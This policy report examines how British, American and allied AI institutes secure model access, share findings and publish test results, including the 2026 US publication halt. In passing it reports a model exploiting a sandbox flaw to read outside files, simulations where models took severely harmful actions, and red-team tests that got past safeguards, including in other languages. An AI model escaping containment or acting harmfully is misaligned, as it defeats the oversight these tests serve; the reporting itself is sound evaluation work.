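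The closest thing to a published access agreement is DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities* (December 2025). Some of its terms are aspirations. Google DeepMind "may offer" engineering help to government departments, will "explore" a version of its Gemini model for officials, and will "seek to develop" another based on the national curriculum for England. The commitment to British scientists is firmer. They "will receive priority access" to the company's latest scientific tools, several of which the memorandum names.

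The memorandum's wording on the institute is firm but vague. Google DeepMind will exchange more technical information with the institute about advanced models, including signs that AI progress is speeding up, effects on the economy and new security risks. The two will also do joint research, with the company giving the institute "priority technical access to its frontier models". That is the only promise of model access in the three published texts. The memorandum does not define "priority", so it is unclear whom the institute comes ahead of. "Technical access" could mean a version without safeguards or just a faster connection to the ordinary product. The clause does not mention unreleased models.

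The memorandum's general terms are more precise. It lasts 36 months, is not legally binding and creates no financial commitments. Signing it neither helps nor harms Google's chances in any competition for government work. That term matters because DSIT hoped to get Google's engineers and classroom software while also running the body that tested Google's models. Outsiders can see this potential conflict because DSIT published the text.

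The memorandum has no term on publishing test results, and its only rules on handling information concern data privacy. A separate non-disclosure agreement could still restrict what either side publishes, because the memorandum leaves "any existing or future binding agreements" unaffected. The Anthropic and OpenAI texts contain similar wording.

Google DeepMind and the institute announced a separate memorandum on joint research at the same time, and the two documents are easy to confuse. The plans for joint publications are part of the research memorandum, whose text neither side appears to have published, so readers have to rely on two differing summaries. The AI Security Institute's *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind* lists shared access to "data and ideas" and two initial subjects: AI's effect on the economy, and ways to monitor the reasoning that models write out before they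 answer. The company's *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute* (Isaac and Larter, 2025) adds "proprietary models" to the list of things shared and includes a third subject, models that act against people's wellbeing even while following instructions correctly.

Loose summarising may explain the differences, but access to proprietary models is an important term, and outsiders cannot check whether the agreement includes it. Joint publication also has a drawback, because co-authors normally have to agree on a text, so the company would have a say over anything the institute published that way. Isaac and Larter mention that the institute has tested the company's most capable models since November 2023. The testing began two years before either memorandum, so it evidently did not depend on the memorandums.

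Neither the AI Security Institute nor Microsoft has published the text of their May 2026 partnership agreement. The institute's *Partnering with Microsoft to strengthen frontier AI safety* describes the research subjects in a few short paragraphs and links to Microsoft's announcement, *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation*, which also covers the American agreement. Microsoft describes joint work to test its models and to develop shared datasets and methods. It does not mention testing before release, which NIST presented as a main purpose of the American agreement. Microsoft promises to "share what we learn", but sets no date and does not say whether this includes unfavourable results.

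Across all these agreements, the public record of the terms looks like this:

| Term | American agreements | British agreements |
|---|---|---|
| Which models | Partly public: "major new models" in 2024 | Partly public for Google DeepMind; unknown for the others |
| When the institute gets them | Public: before and after release. Notice period unknown | Unknown: no published text mentions access before release |
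| Whether safeguards are off | Public as a frequent practice; unknown as a term | Partly public, from the institute's own account |
| Who runs the tests | Public: the centre, sometimes with other agencies | Partly public, from accounts of particular tests |
| Who sees the results first | Unknown | Unknown |
| What the institute may publish | Unknown | Unknown, apart from planned joint papers with Google DeepMind |
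| What the company may publish | Unknown | Unknown |
| How long the agreement lasts | Unknown | Public for Google DeepMind (36 months); unknown for the others |

Britain has published far more text, yet the United States has told the public more about the testing.

### When a company withholds a model

In September 2026 Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 without first giving the UK institute access. According to *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026), this was the first time the company had left the institute out of its pre-release tests. Anthropic broke no published promise, because its memorandum with the British government contains no promise about access.

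Anthropic's reason for withholding the model is uncertain. Two weeks later, Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) reported, citing Politico, that the White House had asked both companies to keep new models from British testers until the US had reviewed them. Politico's sources were two unnamed people, one of them a senior official. Anthropic may also have had its own reason. According to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, the company had paused some outside tests of hacking ability after an incident during the UK institute's work. Neither explanation is complete. The institute had been able to test the previous model, Mythos 5, even though that model had also gone only to selected American organisations after a US government review.

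The White House soon reversed its decision. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) relayed a report in the Telegraph on 11 October that American developers could again give Britain early access. The White House and the two companies did not immediately comment on either story. The British public therefore learned from anonymous sources in Washington that the US government had interrupted the British government's testing, and from a newspaper that it could resume.

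### What companies disclose about government tests

Companies' publications often contain more about government testing than the agreements do. In September 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI published blog posts about their work with the American and British institutes. According to NIST, the posts described concrete security improvements that the companies had made as a result. This is some of the better public evidence that government testing makes products safer. However, both institutes referred readers to the companies' websites for details, so each company could choose which faults to describe.

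Developers also report outside tests in safety documents called system cards. In its July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic named the UK institute as an outside tester that had tried the model on a cyber range, a simulated computer network for practising attacks. Anthropic summarised this test alongside five other evaluations of hacking ability, and concluded that Opus 5 was more capable than Opus 4.8 but much worse than Mythos 5 at exploiting software flaws. The summary shows who did the outside testing and roughly what it covered, but not how far the institute's results shaped the conclusion.

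Anthropic was vaguer two months later, in the card for Mythos 5.1. The company wrote in its summary that "a partner" had seen the model exploit a flaw in its sandbox, the sealed-off environment meant to contain it, and read files outside. Anthropic rated the incident low in severity. Readers of the summary cannot tell whether the partner was a government body or a private firm, or whether it agreed with the rating.

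The UK institute and Anthropic have both described the incident that led Anthropic to pause testing, which allows a rare comparison of two accounts of the same test. The incident involved code that a human rejected, and investigators found no real-world harm. The UK institute emphasised that the set-up did not reflect commercial use, eWeek reports. Anthropic emphasised failures in security controls and in the model's behaviour. Both accounts may well be accurate, but the institute's would reassure an ordinary customer, while Anthropic's raises the possibility that the model would misbehave elsewhere.

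A review of the institute's transcripts was still pending at the time, which suggests that Anthropic can see detailed records of government tests that the public cannot. Anthropic had meanwhile run its own simulations, in which Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions in roughly 80% of runs and Mythos 5.1 in about 30%, although it cautioned that the test did not predict real-world behaviour. The institute had not tested Mythos 5.1 before release, so readers had no British pre-release result to compare with the apparently large improvement in the company's figures.

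### The five questions in both countries

Both governments have announced agreements with the largest developers. Neither appears to publish a complete list, so a company missing from the announcements may have refused to take part or may have an unannounced agreement. The only public terms are the fragments listed in the table.

The United States has published the total number of tests without naming the models, while in Britain readers can piece together individual tests from system cards and the institute's posts. The public learns of many findings through the companies' summaries. Americans became more reliant on these summaries in June 2026, when the US centre stopped publishing its own evaluations. By the end of that month, Republican senator Ted Budd had written to ask the centre to resume, according to his office's *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI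 Models* (2026).

Decisions are usually the hardest part to trace, but two American ones that June were unusually clear. On 26 June OpenAI announced that it was restricting the release of a new model at the Trump administration's request. Hours later, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026), Anthropic announced that the administration had approved a limited release of its strongest cybersecurity model. Both decisions became public through the companies, and it is much harder to establish whether the centre's tests influenced either one.

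In Britain, the clearest public examples of decisions are the fixes that Anthropic and OpenAI described in 2025. The AI Security Institute wrote in October 2026 that it was "not seeking to mandate requirements" for developers. It could still privately ask a company to delay a launch, but no such request seems to have become public.

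## Foreign counterparts: bilateral agreements, joint tests and the International Network

In autumn 2026, the White House reportedly asked Anthropic and OpenAI to keep new models from British testers. The request conflicted with the companies' own arrangements and with a memorandum that Britain and the United States had signed in April 2024, under which their institutes would test AI models together. Like most such agreements, the memorandum covered several kinds of exchange, some much easier to carry out than others.

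Institutes share methods most readily. An institute usually loses little by giving a foreign counterpart its test questions or the software for running them, and it may get corrections in return. The UK institute went further in April 2024 and released its testing software, Inspect, for anyone to use. Staff exchanges are also uncontroversial, but they need visas and security vetting, and agreements tend to promise only to explore them. Test results are more sensitive, because a detailed result can show hostile readers what they could use a model for, and the institute may have agreed with the developer to keep it confidential.

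An institute finds it hardest to share what it gets from companies, which includes access to unreleased models, descriptions of how their safeguards work, and trade secrets that staff pick up during testing. Passing any of this on without the company's permission could breach a non-disclosure agreement. A foreign government may also have AI companies of its own that would profit from the information.

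A government can avoid the problem by dealing directly with the company. Australia signed its own memorandum with Anthropic at a meeting in Canberra between the company's chief executive and the Prime Minister. According to Digital Watch's *Australia and Anthropic deepen AI safety cooperation*, the company will share what it learns about its models' capabilities with Australia's institute. Because the company has agreed to this, Australia doesn't need an ally to pass the information on. Smaller countries may find it harder to get this kind of access to a company.

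### Agreements between two governments

The UK institute announced partnerships with the French research institute Inria, the American institute and the Canadian institute between February and May 2024, and added Australia and Germany in 2026.

The British and American governments agreed their memorandum on 1 April 2024. The next day the UK government published *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024), a note that "summarises key elements" of the memorandum. The full text does not appear to be public. According to the note, the institutes intended to develop a shared approach to testing, run at least one joint test on a publicly accessible model, do technical research together and explore staff exchanges. They also intended to share information across all their activities, in accordance with contracts and with national laws and regulations.

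Those last two words could be a large exception. If the contracts include the institutes' agreements with AI companies, as they presumably do, a developer's agreement with one institute can limit what the other may see. Outsiders cannot tell how much the exception covers, because those agreements are not public either.

The official descriptions also differ on whether the institutes would share access to models. In its announcement, the AI Security Institute described a "landmark agreement" that would let the two bodies "share model access". The government's note does not mention sharing access, and either institute could have tested a publicly accessible model alone. The note may have left out a term of the memorandum, or the institute may have described the agreement loosely. UK Parliament's *UK-US Partnership on AI safety research* (2024), a written statement, gave a similar list of planned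 activities two weeks later. In *U.S. and UK Announce Partnership on Science of AI Safety*, the US Department of Commerce promised that the institutes would work "seamlessly" together. With the full text of the memorandum, readers could have judged whether the White House's request in 2026 went against anything the United States had signed, binding or not.

Britain and Germany, by contrast, published a joint statement. They did so on 30 June 2026, three weeks after Germany's National Security Council formally decided to set up a German institute (Pralle, Frei and colleagues, 2026, *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute*). The statement, reproduced in the German-British Chamber of Industry & Commerce's *UK-Germany joint statement on advanced AI safety and security*, names the bodies involved, which on the German side are the digital ministry, the interior ministry and the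 new institute. The two countries will share best practice on testing, including tests of how AI affects cybersecurity, and align their research priorities. They will also exchange expertise through "novel collaboration between our teams", which the statement does not explain.

The joint statement's terms are all public, but there are very few of them. It has no rules on confidentiality or publication and doesn't mention information from companies. That omission may matter more in Germany than elsewhere. The German minister Wildberger said the cooperation reflected the powers that European law gives to the EU's AI Office. A developer that shares information freely with the British institute might reasonably want to know whether that information could reach the AI Office through Germany.

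### The Australia–UK memorandum

Australia and Britain signed their memorandum in Canberra on 25 May 2026. A photograph from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources shows the two ministers holding signed copies, but neither government seems to have published the text.

Australia has published a summary, the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety* (2026). It lists three aims: sharing information on AI capabilities, risks and testing; joint research; and support for the International Network. The Australian ministers' press release, Charlton and Ayres's *Australia and UK partner to strengthen AI safety and security*, gives the same aims in nearly the same words. The UK government's release, *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks*, adds that the institutes will track how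 AI could be used in cyber-attacks and in defence against them, and that the agreement could lead to staff exchanges.

Less than three months earlier, Australia had published the full text of a similar agreement with Canada. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety collaboration between Australia and Canada* (2026) includes details that a summary leaves out. It does not authorise the two sides to share classified information. Each side is expected to treat what it receives from the other as confidential, unless the information is already public or the provider agrees in writing to release it. A side that intends to disclose confidential information will try to give the other reasonable notice. Where appropriate, the two will also coordinate before releasing general information about their joint work.

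The Canadian memorandum also gives each side 30 days to name the officials in charge and both sides 180 days to draw up a joint workplan. Nothing requires them to publish the workplan, though outsiders would probably learn more from it than from the memorandum. The agreement involves no money and has no legal force, and either side can leave on six months' notice.

None of this seems to need secrecy, and Australia evidently has no general objection to publishing such texts. Britain may have preferred to publish a summary, as it did with the United States in 2024. The memorandum may also contain something more sensitive than its Canadian equivalent, or nobody may have thought to post it.

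The public can therefore answer the first of the five disclosure questions fully, including the day and place of signing. It can answer the second only in part, because the aims are public but the duration, the confidentiality rules and the treatment of companies' information are not. Almost nothing is public about what the partners have done. Neither side appears to have announced a staff exchange, a joint paper or a joint test under the memorandum, though six months may be too short to expect much, since Australia was still setting up its institute when the ministers signed. There also seem to be no public findings or decisions that an outsider could trace to the memorandum. Tracing is even harder because both institutes belong to the International Network and might have done the same work together without a bilateral agreement.

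### The joint tests of 2024, and the one that followed

The British and American institutes have shown that two governments can test an unreleased model together and publish the results. Britain's AI Security Institute posted the two institutes' joint evaluation of an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 19 November 2024, and one of OpenAI's o1 on 18 December. Both tests took place before release, which was more than the institutes had promised, at least in the public summary of their memorandum.

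The institutes tested how well both models could help with biology, hack, and develop software and AI. They also tried to get past Claude 3.5 Sonnet's safeguards, and known techniques usually worked on the version they tested. o1 solved several cryptography challenges that every model they compared it with had failed. The reports named the models, described the tests and gave results, which made them unusually informative about what the partners did and found. However, they came out only after the models had launched, and they didn't establish whether either company had changed anything as a result.

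The UK institute's list of posts includes no further titles mentioning a joint British and American evaluation for the next 19 months. The institutes may have kept exchanging results privately. Meanwhile, the UK institute published tests of several American models under its own name, including one of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026.

The next joint report, published on 23 July 2026, covered Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Moonshot had released the model a week earlier and planned to let anyone download it by 27 July, so the report came out before people could run the model on their own machines. The results, which CAISI (2026) published on its website, came mainly from two tests.

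In the first test, ExploitBench, a model has to turn 41 known flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, into working attacks. Kimi K3 scored 32%, against 24% for GLM-5.2, previously the best downloadable model at hacking. The most serious outcome is running code of the attacker's choosing on the target. Kimi K3 never achieved this, while the most capable models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. The second test simulated a 32-step attack on a company network of about 20 computers, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, and the best American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying.

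The report openly states its limits. The institutes could run only some of their usual tests because of how the company hosted the model, and they based their estimate of its overall hacking ability on ExploitBench alone. The simulated network had no defenders, and setting off alarms carried no penalty. Readers can still get a fairly good idea of how dangerous the model was, but it is harder to tell what each institute contributed because the report treats them as a single tester throughout.

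The subject was also diplomatically easy, because neither government had to protect a Chinese company's confidence. American companies did help indirectly, since the institutes tested their models with safeguards switched off for comparison, but the written findings give those results as averages or without names. No joint report on an unreleased American model seems to have appeared since the one on o1. The Kimi K3 report shows that the two institutes could still publish together a month after the American centre had stopped publishing its own evaluations, but it doesn't show that they would publish jointly about a company whose cooperation they needed.

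### The International Network

The ten founding members of the International Network first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Their mission statement committed them to sharing research findings, domestic test results, ways of interpreting those results and technical tools "as appropriate", which left each member to decide what to share.

The members met again in San Diego in December 2025, alongside a large AI research conference. CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science* reports that they confirmed a change of mandate and name there. The group had been called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The official reason for the change was a sharper focus on the science of testing, but politics probably played a part too, since Britain and the United States had both taken "safety" out of their own institutes' names earlier that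 year. Digital Watch's *Global network strengthens AI measurement and evaluation* reports that the UK also became Network Coordinator, a role it holds for 2026. Public accounts describe the coordinator as guiding the members' work on shared methods, but do not explain how the members chose the coordinator or what it can decide.

The Network's main products so far are advice on testing methods and three joint testing exercises. In February 2026, UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* summarised the San Diego discussions. Members agreed that evaluators should state the purpose of a test before designing it, describe their methods fully enough for others to repeat the work, and write headline findings that a non-specialist can follow. They did not agree on what evaluators should withhold, given that openness about methods can help someone reproduce a dangerous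 capability.

In April 2026 Britain's technology secretary, Liz Kendall, promised guidance on testing in time for the Network's next meeting, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) announced the Network's first best practice document at that meeting, held in Seoul in July. The public document gives outside evaluators guidance on choosing benchmarks, keeping results comparable, drawing out a model's best performance and keeping proper logs.

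Canada's institute addressed the unsettled question in a companion post, *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from the Canadian industry department (ISED). Its recommendations, which are sensible but not binding, start from maximum transparency and then distinguish three audiences. The public should get enough to understand a result without being able to misuse it. Under controls, trusted bodies, including members of the Network, can receive more sensitive material, such as records of how testers got past a model's safeguards. Developers may need the full details to fix faults. The post also advises evaluators to disclose their relationship with the developer and any conflict of interest.

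### Three joint exercises

The Network's testing exercises are the best-documented part of its work. Members chose models they could all use, mostly ones anyone can download, so they had few company secrets to protect.

| Exercise | Named participants | What they tested |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 (pilot) | Led by the United States, the UK and Singapore | One model, Llama 3.1 405B, on general knowledge, invented answers and use of several languages |
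| February 2025 | Led by Singapore, Japan and the UK, with Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Kenya and South Korea | Two models' safeguards in ten languages, including Kiswahili, Farsi and Telugu |
| July 2025 | The same nine | AI agents, for leaks of sensitive information, fraud and hacking |

In the pilot, members ran the same model on two software platforms, Britain's Inspect and Singapore's Moonshot (unrelated to the Chinese company), and documented their choices to see how differences in method changed the results. The report, which NIST and Singapore's institute both host, focuses on lessons about method rather than the model's scores. This was a sensible place to start, because two governments that get different results from the same model need to know whether the model or the test is responsible.

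The second exercise examined whether a model may refuse a dangerous request in English but grant it in another language, a problem that English-speaking institutes could easily miss. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) introduced the work at the Paris summit that February, and fuller results followed. Safeguards were somewhat weaker in other languages than in English, and human reviewers still had to check the automated scoring. The project suits a network because Kenya or Singapore can contribute as much to it as a country with a large AI industry.

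For the third exercise, members moved on to testing agents, AI systems that plan and carry out tasks using tools. The AI Security Institute said the aim was to work towards common practices for testing them, so the findings again mostly concern method. The institute's list of posts, which runs to late October 2026, shows no fourth exercise.

The United States is missing from the official lists of participants in the second and third exercises. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) lists nine of the ten members as participants in February 2025, and the UK institute lists the same nine for July. Neither gives a reason for the American absence. The February exercise took place three weeks after President Trump took office, and his administration's review of its predecessor's AI policy may explain the absence, but the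 American institute may also have been short of staff. It has remained a member, and the 2026 best practice document builds partly on its technical guidance.

Members publish the Network's documents on their own websites, so a reader has to search several countries' pages to find them all. The Network does not appear to publish agendas, minutes or attendance lists for its meetings. Its public summaries report disagreements without identifying the governments on each side. For instance, the San Diego summary records only that "attendees did not reach consensus" on how flexible report templates should be. There is also no public record of how the members decided to change the Network's name, or of whether any member has shown the others a result from an unreleased model. Diplomats would defend some of these omissions as necessary for frank discussion, but that defence is weaker for agendas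 than for minutes.

### A proposal for deciding what to share

The most detailed public analysis of what the institutes should tell one another is *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (Thurnherr, 2025), by a researcher at King's College London. Thurnherr starts from the fact that the British and American institutes have far better access to leading developers than the other members do, and asks what information those two institutes would themselves benefit from sharing.

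Thurnherr gives three reasons for sharing. Common standards spare companies different demands in each country and give them less reason to move to wherever the rules are weakest. Openness builds trust in the UK and US institutes, which hold most of the information about a worldwide risk. Other institutes can do more useful work if they don't have to repeat what these two have already done. The two main risks are that companies may stop cooperating if an institute spreads their secrets, and that every additional recipient makes a leak more likely.

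The proposed procedure has two checks for any piece of information that seems useful to share. One is whether it might be proprietary. The other is whether, if it leaked, it could help someone build more capable AI or endanger national security. If both answers are no, the institutes should share it. A clear yes to either means keeping it from the Network for now, though perhaps sharing it with a trusted ally. Anything uncertain needs a decision case by case. Applied to particular kinds of information, this gives three categories:

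| Thurnherr's category | What it contains |
|---|---|
| "No Brainers" (share by default) | Lessons on running an institute, research agendas, standards for testing and managing risk, testing software, definitions of an AI incident |
| "Gray Area" (decide case by case) | Unfinished research, forecasts of capabilities and risks, detailed testing methods, test results once a model has been released |
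| "High Trust" (do not share by default) | Test results before release, access to unreleased models, companies' reports of cyber incidents, model weights and other trade secrets |

Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who obtains them can run it.

Thurnherr raises the main objection to the "No Brainers" but leaves it out of the procedure. If every institute adopts the same tests, they will all have the same blind spots, and a flawed standard is hard to correct once ten governments have built on it. That is a reason for some institutes to keep developing their own tests, as members did in the pilot exercise when they compared two platforms, but not much of a reason to hide the standards from each other. Most of this category seems safe enough to make public too, and the institutes have already published a good deal of it.

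The "Gray Area" has a more serious weakness. It contains much of what a foreign government would most want to know, but because institutes are instructed to decide according to domestic priorities, one could refuse every request and still follow the framework. Thurnherr's worry about sharing detailed methods is reasonable, since instructions for drawing out a dangerous ability could help a criminal do the same. But the case for caution is weaker for results after a model's release, when people in every member country may be using it and their governments have to deal with whatever it can do. A short summary of the results would often be enough for those governments and would reveal little. Thurnherr accepts that the categories are too broad and that later work should split them up.

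The difficulty with "High Trust" information is timing. A government that learns on launch day that a model can break into hospital networks has no chance to warn its hospitals. In April 2026, the UK institute found that Claude Mythos Preview could exploit security weaknesses, and Kendall told reporters that many other countries wanted to learn from the institute's work. But a developer that found ten governments discussing its unreleased model might well stop giving anyone access, and then there would be no results to share. Thurnherr is probably right to keep weights and trade secrets out of the Network altogether. Early test results are less clear-cut, because an institute could warn other governments in general terms without naming the model or explaining the technique.

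The paper's alternative for sensitive material was to share it only with trusted allies. If the reports about the White House and the British testers are right, that has also proved less dependable than it looked in early 2025. Thurnherr did warn that the framework would need frequent revision as relations between governments and companies changed.

### The United States and China

China does not belong to the Network and had no obvious body to send when the Network began. In 2024 Araujo and colleagues found little sign of government involvement in an organisation called the Chinese AI Safety Network, and found no website for it in Chinese. The United States and China have dealt with each other over AI at a higher level of government and with less paperwork.

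President Trump and President Xi discussed AI when they met in Shenzhen in November 2026. On 20 November, after returning from the trip, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Bessent counted this among the visit's main achievements (The News International, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans*, 2026).

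The agreement did not appear in any written statement released after the talks, Voice of America reported that month in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. China's more general account called for the two countries to keep AI "always under human control", according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026). This is compatible with Bessent's description but does not confirm a specific agreement about military decisions.

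An earlier agreement between the two countries is better documented. When President Biden met Xi in Lima in November 2024, they agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Renshaw and Hunnicutt's *Biden, Xi agree that humans, not AI, should control nuclear arms* quotes that commitment from a White House statement. The statement was short and included no means of enforcement, but it specified what was promised, so anyone could later hold the American government to it. The 2026 agreement, as Bessent described it, is much broader, since it covers all military decisions made with AI, and the only public account of it is an interview.

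The public can check that the presidents met and that Bessent gave this account but, without an agreed text, can't check whether Xi accepted the same commitment or what it requires. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted a week after the interview that neither side had explained how the agreement would work. A human might be "involved" by approving each strike, or by writing a targeting rule months earlier that a machine then applies on its own, and both governments could say they had kept the agreement in either case.

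## Publishing test results, and the American halt of June 2026

Outsiders can check a written test report much more closely than an official's account of a meeting. A good report identifies the exact model, describes the tasks, compares the scores with those of other models and explains the set-up well enough for another laboratory to repeat at least some of the work. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), on a Chinese model, is 21 pages long.

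A business choosing a model can use such a report to check the developer's claims against a test by someone who isn't selling it. Researchers can look for mistakes in the method. Security teams can estimate how long they have before attackers get a new ability. In July 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute compared models that anyone can download with the best closed models, which run only on their developers' terms. It wanted defenders to act before the strongest hacking abilities appeared in models without the same safeguards.

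### One American report

On 1 May 2026, less than six weeks before the halt, the American centre published its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a downloadable Chinese model. CAISI (2026) ran nine benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with scored answers, on this model and three American ones. Six of the benchmarks show the pattern:

| Benchmark | Task | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
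|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hard hacking challenges | 71% | 46% | 32% |
| PortBench | Rewriting software tools in another programming language | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Abstract reasoning puzzles | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing faults in real software | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Advanced science questions | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 | Competition mathematics | 100% | 92% | 97% |

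DeepSeek's model fell well behind the American ones on the first three benchmarks and came close to them on the last three. The centre built PortBench and keeps it private, and few outsiders have seen the ARC-AGI-2 questions the centre used, so developers had little chance to train their models on either. The hacking score is less certain because the centre estimated it from a sample of the tasks.

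The centre combined the benchmarks using item response theory, a method from educational testing. It treats each model as a student with ability θ and each task as an exam question with difficulty δ. The model solves the task with probability σ(θ − δ), where σ is a function that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. When ability equals difficulty, the model succeeds half the time. The centre converted abilities to a points scale where each extra 200 points triples the odds of success. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5 should solve roughly 93% of the tasks that DeepSeek's model has an even chance of solving.

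The centre concluded that DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which had come out eight months earlier. DeepSeek's own figures had suggested a gap of only two months. A government laboratory may be tempted to choose tests that favour its own country's companies, so the centre fixed its set of benchmarks before it saw the results. It also reproduced DeepSeek's published GPQA-Diamond score to check that it was running the model properly. The centre also found that DeepSeek's model was cheaper to run than the closest American equivalent on five of the seven benchmarks where it compared costs.

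### Forty evaluations, about five reports

The centre had completed far more evaluations than it had published. Later accounts sometimes misreported NIST's figure of more than 40 completed evaluations as a count of publications. The Standing's *White House orders federal AI-testing unit CAISI to stop publishing model evaluations* (2026), for example, said that the centre had "already published more than 40 model evaluations".

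The centre published about five public reports on particular models. It published two with its British counterpart in late 2024, on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1. It then published three alone, on DeepSeek's models in September 2025, on Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking later that year, and on DeepSeek V4 Pro. At most about one evaluation in eight therefore led to a public report.

All three later reports were about Chinese models and included American ones for comparison. The centre does not seem to have published a report mainly about an American model after December 2024, eighteen months before it was told to stop. It was not required to publish one. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, notes that the original agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency about testing.

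### Executive Order 14409 and the instruction to stop

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. It gives the main role in testing models' hacking abilities to the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which protects civilian networks. They had 60 days to develop a classified benchmarking process and decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides which models qualify.

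The three bodies also had to design a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government their covered models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The terms of access could include non-disclosure requirements. The order rules out a compulsory licence for new models. It gives the Commerce Department, acting through NIST, only a right to be consulted.

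The order does not name the centre or instruct anyone to stop publishing. It provides for the agencies to share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". It deals only with hacking, while the centre also tests for biological and chemical risks. The Congressional Research Service thought the order left it unclear which organisations should do technical work such as building the benchmarks.

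On 9 June the *Wall Street Journal* reported that administration officials had separately told the centre to pause public reports on its model reviews while the government put the order into effect. Gizmodo's summary of the story, *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, named one of these officials as Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, who advises the president on cybersecurity. The centre would continue testing models internally and working with other agencies.

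The *Journal* did not name its sources, and no written instruction appears to be public. A White House spokeswoman neither confirmed nor denied the story, telling the newspaper only that numerous agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda. The instruction's exact wording is still unknown, as is whether the pause covered every model or only some.

The reported reason was security. Officials had become more worried that advanced models, including Anthropic's Mythos, could help people carry out cyber-attacks or develop biological weapons. The *Journal* also described a contest over who should do the testing. Some officials thought the order gave a new group work that the centre was already doing, and the newspaper described the order as a win for Cairncross and the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. Both explanations could be true, since an official can worry about a leak and also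 want control of the work.

### What the centre went on publishing

The centre has continued to publish some research since the halt, although ABC News reported in November that it "has stopped publishing its research". NIST's list of the centre's output includes reports since the halt on three Chinese models: Z.ai's GLM-5.2, Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Z.ai's GLM-5.3. The centre had published the same number on Chinese models before June. It has also issued guidance on handling incidents during training and testing, and a draft on measuring how far AI increases what people can do, which is open for comment until February 2027.

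CAISI (2026) finished the GLM-5.2 assessment on 8 July and released it later that month, so the visible gap in its reports lasted about eleven weeks. Longer gaps had occurred without any instruction to halt, so an outsider looking at the list of reports might not have noticed the halt without the *Journal*'s story.

The centre may have had permission to continue with Chinese models. The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 told it to publish evaluations of them "as appropriate", and results for a model that anyone can download reveal little about American technology. Officials may also have quietly lifted the pause once the new process was under way.

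Three reports are consistent with a rule against publishing results for the newest American models, but they are too few to distinguish such a rule from an ordinary editorial choice. In May CAISI published GPT-5.5's scores under the model's name. In the written findings on Kimi K3 in July, CAISI and its British partner described the strongest American models only as a group. The GLM-5.2 assessment named two American models, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, but both were several months old by then.

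If the instruction did block particular reports on American models, the public doesn't know which ones or whether the centre had written them.

### Questions from Congress

On 26 June Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, wrote to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, director of the White House science and technology office. Budd (2026) supported the order's security aims and asked them to let the centre publish its research "to the extent possible". He argued that open findings help other researchers. He also thought the centre had shown in its reports how Chinese models compared with American ones and had warned businesses about security flaws in DeepSeek's models.

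Budd did not argue that the public needed to know about American companies' models. If he mainly wanted reports on Chinese models, he got one within a month, on GLM-5.2, though nothing public links that report to his letter.

Democrats were more concerned with how the administration made decisions. On 12 June the Commerce Department had used export controls to order Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, citing a security concern it did not disclose. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. The department lifted the controls on 30 June after private negotiations.

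Five Democratic senators complained about this episode in a letter of 3 August (U.S. Senate, 2026) and sent nine requests to six senior officials. None of the requests was about the halt in publication. The senators asked for the public standards behind such restrictions and the role of each agency, including the centre. They also asked whether independent experts could take part in the benchmarking, and how the government keeps records when it presses a developer to change a model. They wanted an unclassified reply within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary.

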